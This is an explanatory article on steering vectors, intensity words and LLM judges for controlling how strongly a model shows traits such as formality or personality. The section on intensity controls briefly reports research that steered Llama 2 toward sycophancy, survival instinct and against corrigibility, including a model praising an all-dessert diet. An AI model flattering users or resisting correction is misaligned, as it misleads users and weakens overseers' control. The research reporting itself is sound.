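# Controlling how strongly a language model shows a trait: steering coefficients and intensity words

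## Two ways to set how strongly a trait shows

A large language model can write the same invitation formally or casually, and can answer the same question with or without flattery. A trait is a property of how a text is written, such as formality, happiness or sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and its intensity is how strongly the text shows it. Much work on controlling generated text treats a trait only as present or absent, but users often want a particular amount. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, give email as a typical case, because the right degree of formality depends on the email's purpose and reader.

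Suppose a user wants an email that invites a friend to dinner, at four degrees of formality. The obvious way is to change one phrase in the prompt, from "slightly formal" to "moderately formal", "very formal" and "highly formal". These phrases come from a twenty-phrase formality scale used by Zhou and colleagues, which runs from "extremely disrespectful" through "regal" to "transcendent". Adverbs of degree such as "slightly" and "very" are intensity words. People also use them to correct a draft. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites "more concise" and "not that concise" as examples of users' vague corrections.

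The other way leaves the prompt unchanged. While the model writes, a program multiplies a fixed vector for formality by a number that the user picks, the steering coefficient α, and adds the result to the model's internal numbers. For four degrees of formality, the user might try 4, 8, 12 and 16. There is no reason 4 should match "slightly", and this is a large part of the difficulty. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) includes this email. At α = −16 it opened with "Hey [Friend's Name]" and excited language. At α = +16 it opened with "Dear [Friend's Name]", "extend[ed] a warm invitation", used no contractions and followed the conventions of a letter. High strengths also changed the content. In another example, an apology for a noisy party, the model claimed that "the noise was not my fault".

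### From an added vector to a different word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It first turns every token of the text so far into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Models have anywhere from 12 layers to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total, called the residual stream, is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The activation, h, is the value of that total for one token at one layer.

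After the final layer, the model turns the last token's activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then draws the next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

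Steering changes h on the way up. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation as

h ← h + αv

where v is the steering vector. To obtain v, researchers run the model on a set of texts that show the trait and on a set that lack it or show its opposite, and record the activations at the chosen layer. They average the activations within each set and subtract the second average from the first.

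A positive α pushes the text towards the trait, a negative α pushes it the other way, and α = 0 leaves the model as it was. The method rests on a widely held hypothesis that models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations. The addition can reach the output because all later layers read from the same residual stream, and whatever enters the stream stays there unless some layer removes it. (Clamping, a related method, fixes the strength of one learned feature at a chosen value instead of adding to whatever is there.)

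Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each unit of α moves a given logit by a fixed amount. As an invented example, suppose such a model has only two possible openings for the email, "Hey" and "Dear". The logit for "Dear" starts 2 points below the logit for "Hey", and each unit of α raises it by 1 point relative to "Hey". In the last step, the softmax gives "Dear" a probability of 12% at α = 0, then 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% at α = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Equal increases in α therefore raise the probability by unequal amounts. The relationship is more complicated in real models, since the vector is usually added at a middle layer and the layers above transform it.

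### Where steering vectors came from

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the method as activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They built each vector from a single pair of prompts. For example, they subtracted the model's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love". Adding this vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. They called α the injection coefficient and typically kept it below 15.

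They also reported state-of-the-art results at reducing toxicity and turning negative film reviews positive, but withdrew that claim in a 2025 revision of the paper, which also circulates under the title *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*. On one standard toxicity test, their vector gave a 20% improvement over the unsteered model, compared with 29% for the best competing method.

A vector from one pair of prompts carries a lot of noise. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023; often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024) therefore averaged the vectors from many pairs, sometimes hundreds. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. Since the rest of the text is identical,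 the subtraction cancels out most of what is unrelated to the behaviour. They added the averaged vector at every token after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating only dessert at all meals, Llama 2 called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector at α = +2, and declined to recommend the diet at α = −2.

### What each kind of control needs access to

Anyone who can prompt a model can use intensity words. Using a coefficient also requires access to the model's internals, because the program has to read activations to build v and then alter them while the model generates. Many people reach a model only through a company's API, an interface that takes in text and sends text back. Turner and colleagues noted that such interfaces generally do not expose activations, so their method cannot be used through them. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as well as on open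 models, but edited activations only in Mistral and Llama 2, whose parameters they had.

An advantage of the coefficient α is that it is continuous. It can be set to 8 or 8.1, whereas a token is either in the prompt or not, as Turner and colleagues point out. They could make a model talk more about weddings by raising α, without changing the prompt. But someone has to choose both α and the layer, which they concede makes the method less user-friendly than prompting.

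A slider may use either kind of control. Zhang and colleagues review earlier interfaces, including one that used steering vectors and another that wrote a rating "on a scale from 0 to 10" into the prompt. Their own sliders instead adjust the probabilities of the next token directly. This does not change the activations, but it still requires access to the step at which the model picks its tokens.

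### Four things to ask of an intensity control

Whether the setting is a phrase or a number, a good control should show more of the trait at higher settings, change the text in even steps, produce the level the user requests, and work similarly across prompts. In practice, a control can meet some of these criteria and fail others, as figures from Panickssery and colleagues show. They gave Llama 2 13B Chat 50 test questions per behaviour and recorded the average probability the model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. The last two columns repeat α = +1 with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asks for the behaviour or its opposite.

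| Behaviour | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 | α = +1, prompt asks for it | α = +1, prompt asks for the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

A control is monotonic, or keeps the order, if a higher setting never gives a lower average intensity. With no system prompt, survival instinct and corrigibility both rise as α increases, but sycophancy peaks at α = 0 and falls by 0.03 at α = +1. This drop is small, and the sycophancy vector did raise the score when GPT-4 rated free-form answers instead. But the same drop appears under both system prompts, so chance is not an obvious explanation.

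In other studies, trait strength follows α more consistently. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) finds a monotonic relation between α and the strength of three personality traits, as scored by a language model prompted to act as a judge. The result excludes settings that raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, by more than half.

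The same study also describes "predictable linearity", which is a stronger claim because a curve can rise throughout without rising evenly. For survival instinct, the step from α = −1 to 0 adds 0.07, while the step from 0 to +1 adds 0.28, four times as much. A user moving a slider would see little change over the first step and much more over the second. Intensity phrases can be uneven too. "Very formal" is below "highly formal" on the ladder, but no rule of English sets the distance between them or makes it equal to the distance from "slightly" to "moderately".

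Even if every step in a setting changed the trait by the same amount, a user would still need to find out which setting gives the level they want. In the table, with no system prompt, survival instinct starts at 0.35 and needs a positive coefficient to reach 0.50, while corrigibility starts at 0.57 and needs a negative one. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Persona Dosing* that the value of a coefficient "has no intrinsic behavioral meaning", and that the same value can give different levels for different traits and models.

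The value of α means little on its own, because doubling the length of v and halving α adds exactly the same vector to the model. The values in use therefore vary. The formality email used values from −16 to +16, and the dessert question used ±2. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) applies the same formula at all layers at once, but only at the final token of the input. The model's output turned to gibberish there once α went beyond 0.4 in either direction.

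Hitting a requested level therefore takes calibration, which means measuring the trait's intensity at a range of settings and using the measurements to look up the setting for each request. Jin and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of this look-up from reach, the highest intensity a control can give while the text stays intelligible. Their calibration tests used a trained controller with its own strength setting instead of a fixed vector. Only 14 of 28 requests fell within the measured range for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 22 of 28 for Llama-3.1-8B. For requests within range, though, Gemma's average error was smaller, at 4.7 points on a 100-point scale compared with 6.1 for Llama.

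The average intensity can match its target even when individual texts vary widely. Ten emails that all score 50 for formality have the same average as five that score 0 and five that score 100, but only the first set would satisfy someone who asked for 50. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep two separate scores, one for how far the average intensity is from its target and one for how much intensity varies between queries at the same setting. A control can also be consistent but inaccurate, for example if it overshoots by 20 points on every prompt.

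The effect of a coefficient varies for a known reason. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that contrastive activation addition does not account for how much of the behaviour the model would already show in a given context. The program adds the same αv to a text that already has plenty of the trait and to one that has none, so α does not fully determine the result. In the corrigibility row of the table, the model's probability of a corrigible answer at α = +1 is 0.93 under one system prompt and 0.59 under the other. Similarly, an email to a bank starts out more formal than a note to a friend, so a coefficient that makes the note politely formal may make the email pompous.

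## Measuring how strongly a text shows a trait

To check whether a control keeps the order or hits its target, a researcher must measure how formal, angry or flattering a text is. Such traits have no standard unit. A program can measure a few of them by counting, as Zhou and colleagues do when they measure conciseness by the number of words. For the rest, researchers usually use a judge, a second language model that either scores one text at a time or decides which of two texts shows more of the trait.

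### Scoring one text from 0 to 100

Jin and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as their judge. They give it a description of the trait, the user's question and the answer to score, and it must reply with a number from 0 to 100. In the template from *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), 0 means the trait is absent and 100 means it is strongly present.

The program does not simply record the number the judge writes. It reads the probabilities of the judge's 20 most likely tokens, which is as many as OpenAI's interface returns, according to *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025). It keeps the tokens that are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and averages them, weighting each number z by its probability p(z):

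score = Σ z·p(z) ÷ Σ p(z)

Suppose the judge gives 50% probability to "70", 30% to "75", 10% to "80" and the remaining 10% to words. The weighted sum of the numbers is 35 + 22.5 + 8 = 65.5, and dividing it by their total probability, 0.9, gives a score of 72.8. If the numbers together have less than 25% of the probability, Jin and colleagues treat the score as missing. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses the same cut-off, explaining that the judge has probably refused or something else has gone wrong.

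The averaging partly corrects judge models' tendency to overuse certain scores. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked several models to rate political texts from 1 to 9 and found that the scores clustered on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B gave a 1 or an 8 to most of the campaign advertisements it rated for negativity. On a scale from 0 to 100, models often pick multiples of 5 or 10. This clustering can make a response curve jump suddenly when the texts change gradually. A weighted average smooths some of this out, since a judge that splits its probability between 70 and 80 gets a score between them. It makes little difference when the judge puts nearly all its probability on one number, and Llama-3.3-70B's scores stayed clustered even after averaging.

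### Rating texts by comparing them in pairs

Zhou and colleagues avoid numbers in the judge's answer altogether. They show GPT-4 two responses and ask which expresses more anger, or more of whichever trait they are measuring. A program then turns many such choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use to rank players. The gap between two ratings fixes the probability that the judge picks text A over text B:

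P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The formula predicts that the higher-rated text will win 64% of comparisons when the gap is 100 points, 76% when it is 200 and 91% when it is 400. In the usual procedure, all texts start with the same rating. After each comparison, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move if the formula had favored the loser. With enough comparisons, the ratings settle at values whose predicted percentages match how often the judge picks each text.

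On the resulting anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" scores about 860, "I'm quite upset about this" about 1572 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" about 2134. Zhou and colleagues sorted the sentences into ten levels, each 140 points wide. By the formula, GPT-4 would pick the angrier of two sentences 140 points apart about 69% of the time, so neighbouring levels overlap a good deal.

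To check the ratings, human annotators also compared pairs of sentences with different rating gaps. The share who chose the higher-rated sentence closely followed the Elo curve. Ratings based on GPT-3.5's choices fitted people's choices less well.

Pairwise judging can require many comparisons, because 300 texts make 44,850 possible pairs. Zhou and colleagues therefore rate a library of 300 sentences thoroughly, then place each new text by comparing it with library sentences of similar rating. In a simulation, this took as little as a third of the comparisons that other strategies needed. The library also provides a fixed reference for Elo ratings, which have no natural zero or maximum and are meaningful only relative to the other texts in the pool. To set targets, Zhou and colleagues inspected the library, chose the lowest and highest rating they wanted for each trait, and spaced ten targets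 evenly between them.

Licht and colleagues compared language models' scores and pairwise choices with a human scale. They built the scale from people's pairwise choices using the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same curve as Elo in different units. They showed the models each pair in both orders, because models can favour a text for its position. The models' pairwise choices matched the human scale better than their raw scores did, but not better than their probability-weighted scores. With five scored examples in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B's weighted scores for the advertisements had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human scale, compared with 0.87 for its pairwise choices.

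People, by contrast, are more reliable when they compare texts than when they score them. The models' advantage in scoring is also mainly in ranking texts. On a third set of texts, speeches rated for grandstanding, the same model's weighted scores ranked the speeches better than its pairwise choices did but had a larger root mean squared error (0.29 compared with 0.19). The human scale also came from pairwise choices, which may have helped the pairwise method here.

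### Comparing the scores with the requests

Once each text has a score, several statistics can describe how well a control works, and they can lead to different conclusions. In this invented test, a user requests formality levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80, first with four intensity phrases and then with four coefficients. Each entry in the upper rows is the average judge score over many prompts.

| | Words | Coefficient |
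|---|---|---|
| Request 20 | 45 | 12 |
| Request 40 | 45 | 35 |
| Request 60 | 70 | 68 |
| Request 80 | 72 | 60 |
| Rank correlation | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Slope | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Mean absolute error | 12 | 10.25 |

Rank correlation measures only order. It replaces the requests and the scores with their ranks and correlates the ranks, so 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The two phrases that score 45 share a rank, so the intensity words get 0.95 rather than 1. The steering coefficient's top two levels score in the wrong order, so it gets 0.80. The measure is crude with only four levels, because swapping any two neighbours lowers the correlation by 0.2, whether their scores differ by eight points or half a point.

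The slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, plotted against the requests, shows how many points measured intensity rises for each extra point requested. The ideal is 1. With intensity words, it rises by about half a point. Zhang and colleagues also report how far the slope is from 1, which penalises both a control that overreacts and one that barely responds. A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee accuracy, because scores of 40, 60, 80 and 100 could have that slope and still miss every request by 20.

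Mean absolute error is the average distance between the requested level and the score, whether the score is too high or too low. The intensity words miss by 25, 5, 10 and 8 points, an average of 12. The steering coefficient misses by 8, 5, 8 and 20 points, an average of 10.25.

The coefficient is therefore closer to the requested level on average, but a user who raises the request from 60 to 80 gets a less formal email. With intensity words, a higher request never produces a less formal email, but the two lowest requests produce the same level of formality. Someone adjusting a slider until an email feels right would probably mind the reversal more, while a researcher who needs a set of texts near 20 would prefer the coefficient. The averages also don't show that about half of the words' total error comes from the lowest request and about half of the coefficient's comes from the highest.

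### What an average score leaves out

Each score in the invented table is an average over prompts, and individual answers can differ widely from it. In a real experiment, Jin and colleagues asked a Llama model for sycophancy of 40, and the mean score was 38.1 across ten questions with ten answers each. But one answer, to a user who thinks smartphones have made people worse at coping with boredom, scored 83.4. At a request of 80, an answer to the same question scored 84.3, so that user would have found the two settings hard to tell apart.

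Zhou and colleagues measure variation between queries by taking the standard deviation of the ratings at each setting and averaging it over the settings. A large spread may mean that the control works differently on different prompts, or that the model's answers to a single prompt vary by chance. Sampling several answers to each prompt distinguishes these two causes.

Incoherent text can also get a high trait score. For example, a response that repeats "wonderful" forty times might score well for happiness. Most steering studies therefore ask the judge for a separate coherence score. The prompt reproduced in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) assigns 0 to text that is not valid English, 50 to rambling that partly makes sense, and 100 to an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question. It includes an instruction to ignore whether the answer is correct.

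In one of Jin and colleagues' tests, requesting a humour score of 80 produced a mean of 79.3, but mean coherence was 68.4, below the average of 75 they require. Studies differ in the minimum they set and in whether it applies to averages or single answers. *Inoculation Prompting*, which tests fine-tuned models, discards single answers that score below 30 for coherence. A laxer rule will make the same control seem usable over a wider range.

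Relevance is a separate requirement, because a letter can be formal and readable but about the wrong subject. Zhou and colleagues have GPT-4-turbo mark each response 1 if it is relevant to the query and 0 if not. Some coherence prompts partly cover relevance. *ORBIT* (2026) shows its judge both the question and the answer, and counts responsiveness to the question as part of coherence. The prompt in *Beyond Linear Steering* includes only the generated text, so a fluent answer to a different question could pass.

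The judge's scale can also distort a response curve. If scores stop rising as the coefficient grows, the model may have reached saturation, or the judge's scores may already be at the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale, but two Qwen3 judges put most of their scores near 10. If a judge like that scored steered texts, the curve would flatten while the texts were still changing.

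Pairwise comparison can show whether a trait is still growing when its scores level off. Suppose texts at coefficients of 8 and 12 score 96 and 97, but a judge who sees them side by side picks the text from the higher setting as the stronger example 80% of the time. That is a gap of about 240 Elo points, so the trait is still growing and the scores have leveled off because of a ceiling in the judge's scoring.

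### How far to trust a judge

Steering studies often validate their judges against human judgments, but the tests tend to be easy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gave people pairs of texts in which the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70. Agreement on such pairs shows that a judge can tell a strong case from a weak one, but graded control requires it to tell a 40 from a 60. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), three people each compared ten pairs per persona, and they agreed with the judge on 29 of 30 comparisons for humour and all 30 for passion. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses its judge's scores more cautiously, only to sort responses into three bins on a scale from 0 to 100.

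Evidence on finer distinctions is mixed. The most favourable comes from *PERSONA* (2026), where three human experts and GPT-4.1-mini rated 20 responses per trait from 1 to 5. The average correlation was 0.91, and the mean scores were almost identical (3.29 for the experts and 3.28 for the judge). Zhang and colleagues had three people rate the style of 126 outputs from 1 to 7 and found only moderate agreement with their judge (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 means raters agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree). The two statistics are not directly comparable, but a judge that suits one set of traits may not suit another.

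Larger studies of judges mostly concern the quality of answers, so they bear on trait scores only indirectly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if both sides give the same numbers, not just the same order. On a scale from 0 to 100, the averaged model scores agreed with the averaged human scores at 0.84. That figure pools very different tasks, with agreement of 0.93 for how similar two sentences are in meaning, 0.57 for the quality of summaries and 0.47 for open-ended answers. Rating formality or warmth is arguably closer to the last two.

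A model can score texts consistently but inaccurately. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34, although the humans agreed with one another almost perfectly. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. Both models are weak judges by current standards, but stronger judges can have the same problem. As *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, running the same prompt again measures only sampling noise. A proper test of a judge also involves rewording the scoring instruction.

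The range of the rating scale also matters. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the answers, criteria and judge fixed and changed only the scale. They converted all scores to a range of 0 to 100 and compared them with those from a 0 to 5 scale. Across twelve alternative scales, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Rounding to whole numbers on the 0 to 5 scale could explain shifts of up to 10 points, but not larger ones. Changing the scale affected scores more on tasks that call for judgement, such as rating writing, than on tasks with a checkable answer.

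A finer scale does not necessarily help. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), judges were modestly more reliable with five points than with three, but seven points brought no consistent further gain. Li and colleagues found that judges agreed with people best overall on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on 0 to 10, with 0 to 100 in between.

Using a second judge helps guard against the quirks of the first. *ORBIT* rescored all the outputs from one experiment with a judge from another company, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.78 for the trait and 0.86 for coherence. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that a free local judge and GPT-4.1-mini produced similarly shaped response curves for the same steered texts. However, two judges can share a bias, so agreement between them cannot replace a comparison with human ratings.

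Changing how a trait is measured affects the ranking of texts less than the distances between their scores. When *Judging What We Cannot Solve* reworded its judges' prompt, the scores shifted but the rankings correlated above 0.9. Llama-3.3-70B's scores for the advertisements were bunched together and had much larger errors than Qwen-2.5-72B's, but they ranked the advertisements about as well. Claims that a control is monotonic are therefore more reliable than claims about its slope or its error. In the invented test, the coefficient's lead of 1.75 points in mean error could easily disappear with another judge or another scale. The reversal from 68 to 60 is more likely to remain, but eight points is small enough that it also needs checking with a second judge.

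## Setting the intensity with words

Psychologists measured how "slightly" and "very" change the strength of an adjective decades before people used these words in prompts. Their work is a useful guide to choosing words for an intensity scale, though a language model may not respond to the words as people do.

### How people read intensity words

Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that some words multiply the values that people attach to other words:

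value of the phrase = c × s

Here s is the adjective's value on a scale where 0 is neutral, and c is the adverb's multiplier. Ratings from an earlier study fitted the rule. Cliff's better-known article, *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959), reported a survey in which adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" again behaved as fairly stable multipliers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "formal" has a value of +2 and "casual" a value of −2, and that "slightly" multiplies by 0.5 and "very" by 1.5. Then "slightly formal" is +1, "very formal" is +3 and "very casual" is −3. If the rule holds, "formal" alone is a separate level between "slightly formal" and "very formal". Weakening "formal" also never takes it past neutral, so a scale that includes casual writing needs a second adjective.

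*A Comprehensive Grammar of the English Language* (1985), by Quirk, Greenbaum, Leech and Svartvik, gives the usual classification of these adverbs. It separates amplifiers, which strengthen a meaning, from downtoners, which weaken it, and divides the two groups into six classes in total. These examples come from the word lists reproduced in *#4236. intensifier の分類* (2020), an entry in hellog, a Japanese blog on the history of English.

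| Group | Class | Rough meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifiers | Maximizers | to the top of the scale | completely, extremely, utterly |
| Amplifiers | Boosters | to a high degree | highly, greatly, strongly |
| Downtoners | Compromisers | to a fair degree | rather, sort of, more or less |
| Downtoners | Diminishers | to a small degree | slightly, somewhat, mildly |
| Downtoners | Minimizers | to almost no degree | barely, hardly, scarcely |
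| Downtoners | Approximators | not quite reaching it | almost, nearly, virtually |

The classes have a rough order, but the lists do not rank the words within a class, such as "highly" and "greatly". Some words also belong to several classes. "Quite", for example, is in three. It means "completely" in "the bottle is quite empty" and "fairly" in "he plays quite well". According to hellog, it generally means "fairly" with words that come in degrees and "completely" with words that do not. "Quite formal" should therefore mean "fairly formal", but it is easier to leave "quite" out of the scale.

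People also disagree about how strong these words are. In *Quantifying the qualities of language*, Hancock and Volante (2020) asked people to assign numbers to expressions of probability and to questionnaire labels, such as degrees of agreement. The numbers differed considerably from person to person, and on average they were closer together than the equal spacing that such questionnaires assume. A model that followed human usage perfectly would therefore still disappoint some users, and the steps between its levels would be uneven.

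### Ten words that gave five amounts

In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested whether a model turns different intensity words into different numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, managed a simulated team whose working time was split between three tasks. It could change the split only by calling a tool with new percentages. The instruction was "Architects should spend [WORD] more time on innovation", and only the intensity word changed.

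Tabach arranged ten words in six tiers, from weakest to strongest: "slightly" and "marginally"; "somewhat" and "mildly"; "moderately"; "considerably" and "substantially"; "significantly"; and "drastically" and "dramatically". The Quirk classification inspired the order, but its lists include only three of the ten words ("slightly", "somewhat" and "mildly"), and no one has surveyed people to check whether they would order the words this way.

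Tabach ran each prompt 30 times at temperature 0, where the model almost always picks its most probable token, and 30 times at 0.7, where it samples more freely. Each run used a fresh session. There were 6,620 runs in total, including a few controls and the prompts described below that include a starting value.

At temperature 0, the ten words produced only five different median allocations. The four weakest words gave 50% in all 120 runs. The stronger words gave 60%, 65% or 70%, with "drastically" and "dramatically" both at 70%. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have treated the word as an instruction to keep things moderate, not to make a medium-sized increase. "Considerably" also gave a higher allocation than "substantially", although the two share a tier.

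The allocations still broadly followed the order of the words, with a rank correlation of 0.845 between a word's tier and its allocation. Getting only five different outputs from ten words is a lesser problem, since several of the words are near-synonyms and Tabach's own scale has only six tiers. The reversal at "moderately" would be more serious for a slider.

It is harder to say why the weak words all gave 50%. The prompt did not state how much time the architects already spent on innovation, so "slightly more" had no definite answer, and half may have been a safe guess. The model may also give 50% for any request for an increase. A prompt with no intensity word would have helped settle this, but the experiment did not include one.

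#### When the prompt states the starting value

In the larger part of the experiment, the prompt gave the current allocation, one of ten starting values between 0% and 89%, and asked the model to "slightly increase" or "drastically increase" it. The word now made much less difference overall. Tabach ranked all the resulting allocations and calculated how much of the variation in rank each grouping explained, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The result was 0.782 for starting value and 0.079 for word. These figures come from separate tests, so they are not shares of one total.

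Part of that gap arises because the outcome was the final allocation rather than the size of the change. An increase from 75%, for example, can only end between 75% and 100%. Starting values ranged from 0% to 89%, so they would explain much of the variation in final allocations even if the model treated every word consistently.

The overall figures also average over two opposite patterns:

| Starting value | Variation explained by the word | Variation explained by the starting value |
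|---|---|---|
| 0% to 25% | 65.3% | 12.5% |
| 32% to 75% | 6.5% | 88.0% |

Tabach chose where to split the data after seeing the results, but the gap between strong and weaker words changes a lot with the starting allocation. When the start was 0% or 5%, the strong words produced allocations about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker words did. At 50% the gap was 5 points, and at 75% all ten words gave 80%. The 100% limit cannot explain that last result, because "drastically" could still have produced a higher allocation than "slightly".

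The words also kept their order better with a low starting value than with none. The rank correlation was above 0.91 for starting values of 0% to 10%, compared with 0.845 without one. So telling the model the starting value can make intensity words more reliable, as long as the value has room to change.

Some words stopped working when the starting value was close to the limit. At a starting value of 89%, the five weakest words always led to a small increase. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", the model changed nothing in all 90 runs and replied in text instead, usually pointing out that the allocations had to add up to 100%. "Dramatically" led to the same refusal in 29 of 30 runs. "Drastically", which had been indistinguishable from "dramatically" without a starting value, led to a refusal only twice and otherwise to a median of 91.2%. Perhaps the model took "drastically"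 to mean "as much as possible", a request it can meet even when little room is left.

Raising the temperature to 0.7 made the answers more varied but did not separate the words much better. The words produced six distinct medians instead of five, and the rank correlation was 0.834.

These results cover only increases in numeric actions, by one model in one invented setting. Tabach did not measure style. An email has no obvious maximum formality, and its formality and warmth don't have to add up to 100%. The dependence on a starting point still seems likely to carry over to editing, because an instruction like "Make this slightly more formal" asks for a change from an existing draft. A model may well respond differently to a chatty draft than to one that already reads like a legal notice.

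### Nine levels of a personality trait

Intensity words look much better in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), which used prompts to set each of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) at nine levels. The team later extended the study to newer models and published a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It covers 18 models and tests graded prompts on 12 of them.

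The nine levels need only three intensity words, because each scale runs between a pair of opposite adjectives. For one aspect of extraversion, the levels are:

1. extremely silent
2. very silent
3. silent
4. a bit silent
5. neither silent nor talkative
6. a bit talkative
7. talkative
8. very talkative
9. extremely talkative

A prompt applies the same intensity word to several adjectives from a set of 104. At level 4, the model has to answer as someone who is a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent, a bit timid and so on. To keep the results from depending on one character, the researchers combined each of the 45 settings (five traits at nine levels) with 50 short biographies containing details such as a favourite food.

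Each model then filled in a 300-item personality questionnaire, which gives a score from 1 to 5 for each trait. Four of the models also wrote social media posts in character, and separate software trained on people's real posts estimated the writer's personality. These are the results for extraversion:

| Model | Rank correlation, questionnaire | Median score, lowest to highest level | Rank correlation, posts |
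|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 | 2.32 to 3.10 | not tested |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.94 | 1.16 to 4.40 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 1.07 to 4.72 | 0.85 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.97 | 1.07 to 4.98 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 1.02 to 4.90 | 0.83 |

Averaged over the five traits, the questionnaire correlation was at least 0.80 for 11 of the 12 models. But a correlation of 0.80 doesn't guarantee a large change in score. Changing the wording from "extremely" introverted to "extremely" extraverted moved Mistral 7B's score by less than a fifth of the available range, while GPT-4o's score moved across nearly all of it.

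The questionnaire is also a fairly easy test, because a model that has just read "I'm extremely talkative" can match "extremely" to the strongest answer on the form without changing how it writes. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) questions whether such questionnaires measure the same thing in a model as in a person. The posts are better evidence for anyone who wants to control style, and their correlations were lower. GPT-4o averaged 0.97 over the five traits on the questionnaire and 0.82 in its posts. For Flan-PaLM, openness reached only 0.47. Most of these figures are still high, so stronger words do lead the larger models to show a trait more strongly in their writing.

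This fits better with Tabach's results than it first appears to. Serapio-García and colleagues used three clearly different adverbs, the plain adjective and its opposite, rather than near-synonyms such as "slightly" and "marginally", and they repeated the request across several adjectives. Their main statistic also changes little when levels merge. If the average scores were the same for levels 1 and 2, for 3 and 4, for 6 and 7, and for 8 and 9, only five different averages would remain, but their rank correlation with the nine levels would still be 0.98. A high correlation therefore does not show that a model has nine usable levels.

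Control weakened when one prompt set all five traits at once, each to "extremely high" or "extremely low". The average distance between the low and high medians shrank from about 3.5 points to 2.5 for GPT-4o, and from about 3.1 to 1.3 for Llama 2-Chat 70B. If a prompt asks for an email that is very formal, a bit warm and extremely brief, each phrase may therefore work less well than it would alone.

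### Describing the levels, or numbering them

A prompt can also describe each level of a trait. *SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) studied sixteen narrower personality traits in GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It began with an existing method that does not specify a level. The prompt opens with a vivid description of someone who has the trait, and the model then answers a questionnaire. The description often lowered the score for the trait it was meant to raise. This happened for 11 of the 16 traits in Claude, 10 in Gemini and 3 in GPT-4o. Claude's warmth score fell by 2.6 points, from 4.9 out of 5, after a description meant to make it warm. The high starting score left little room for a rise but does not explain so large a fall.

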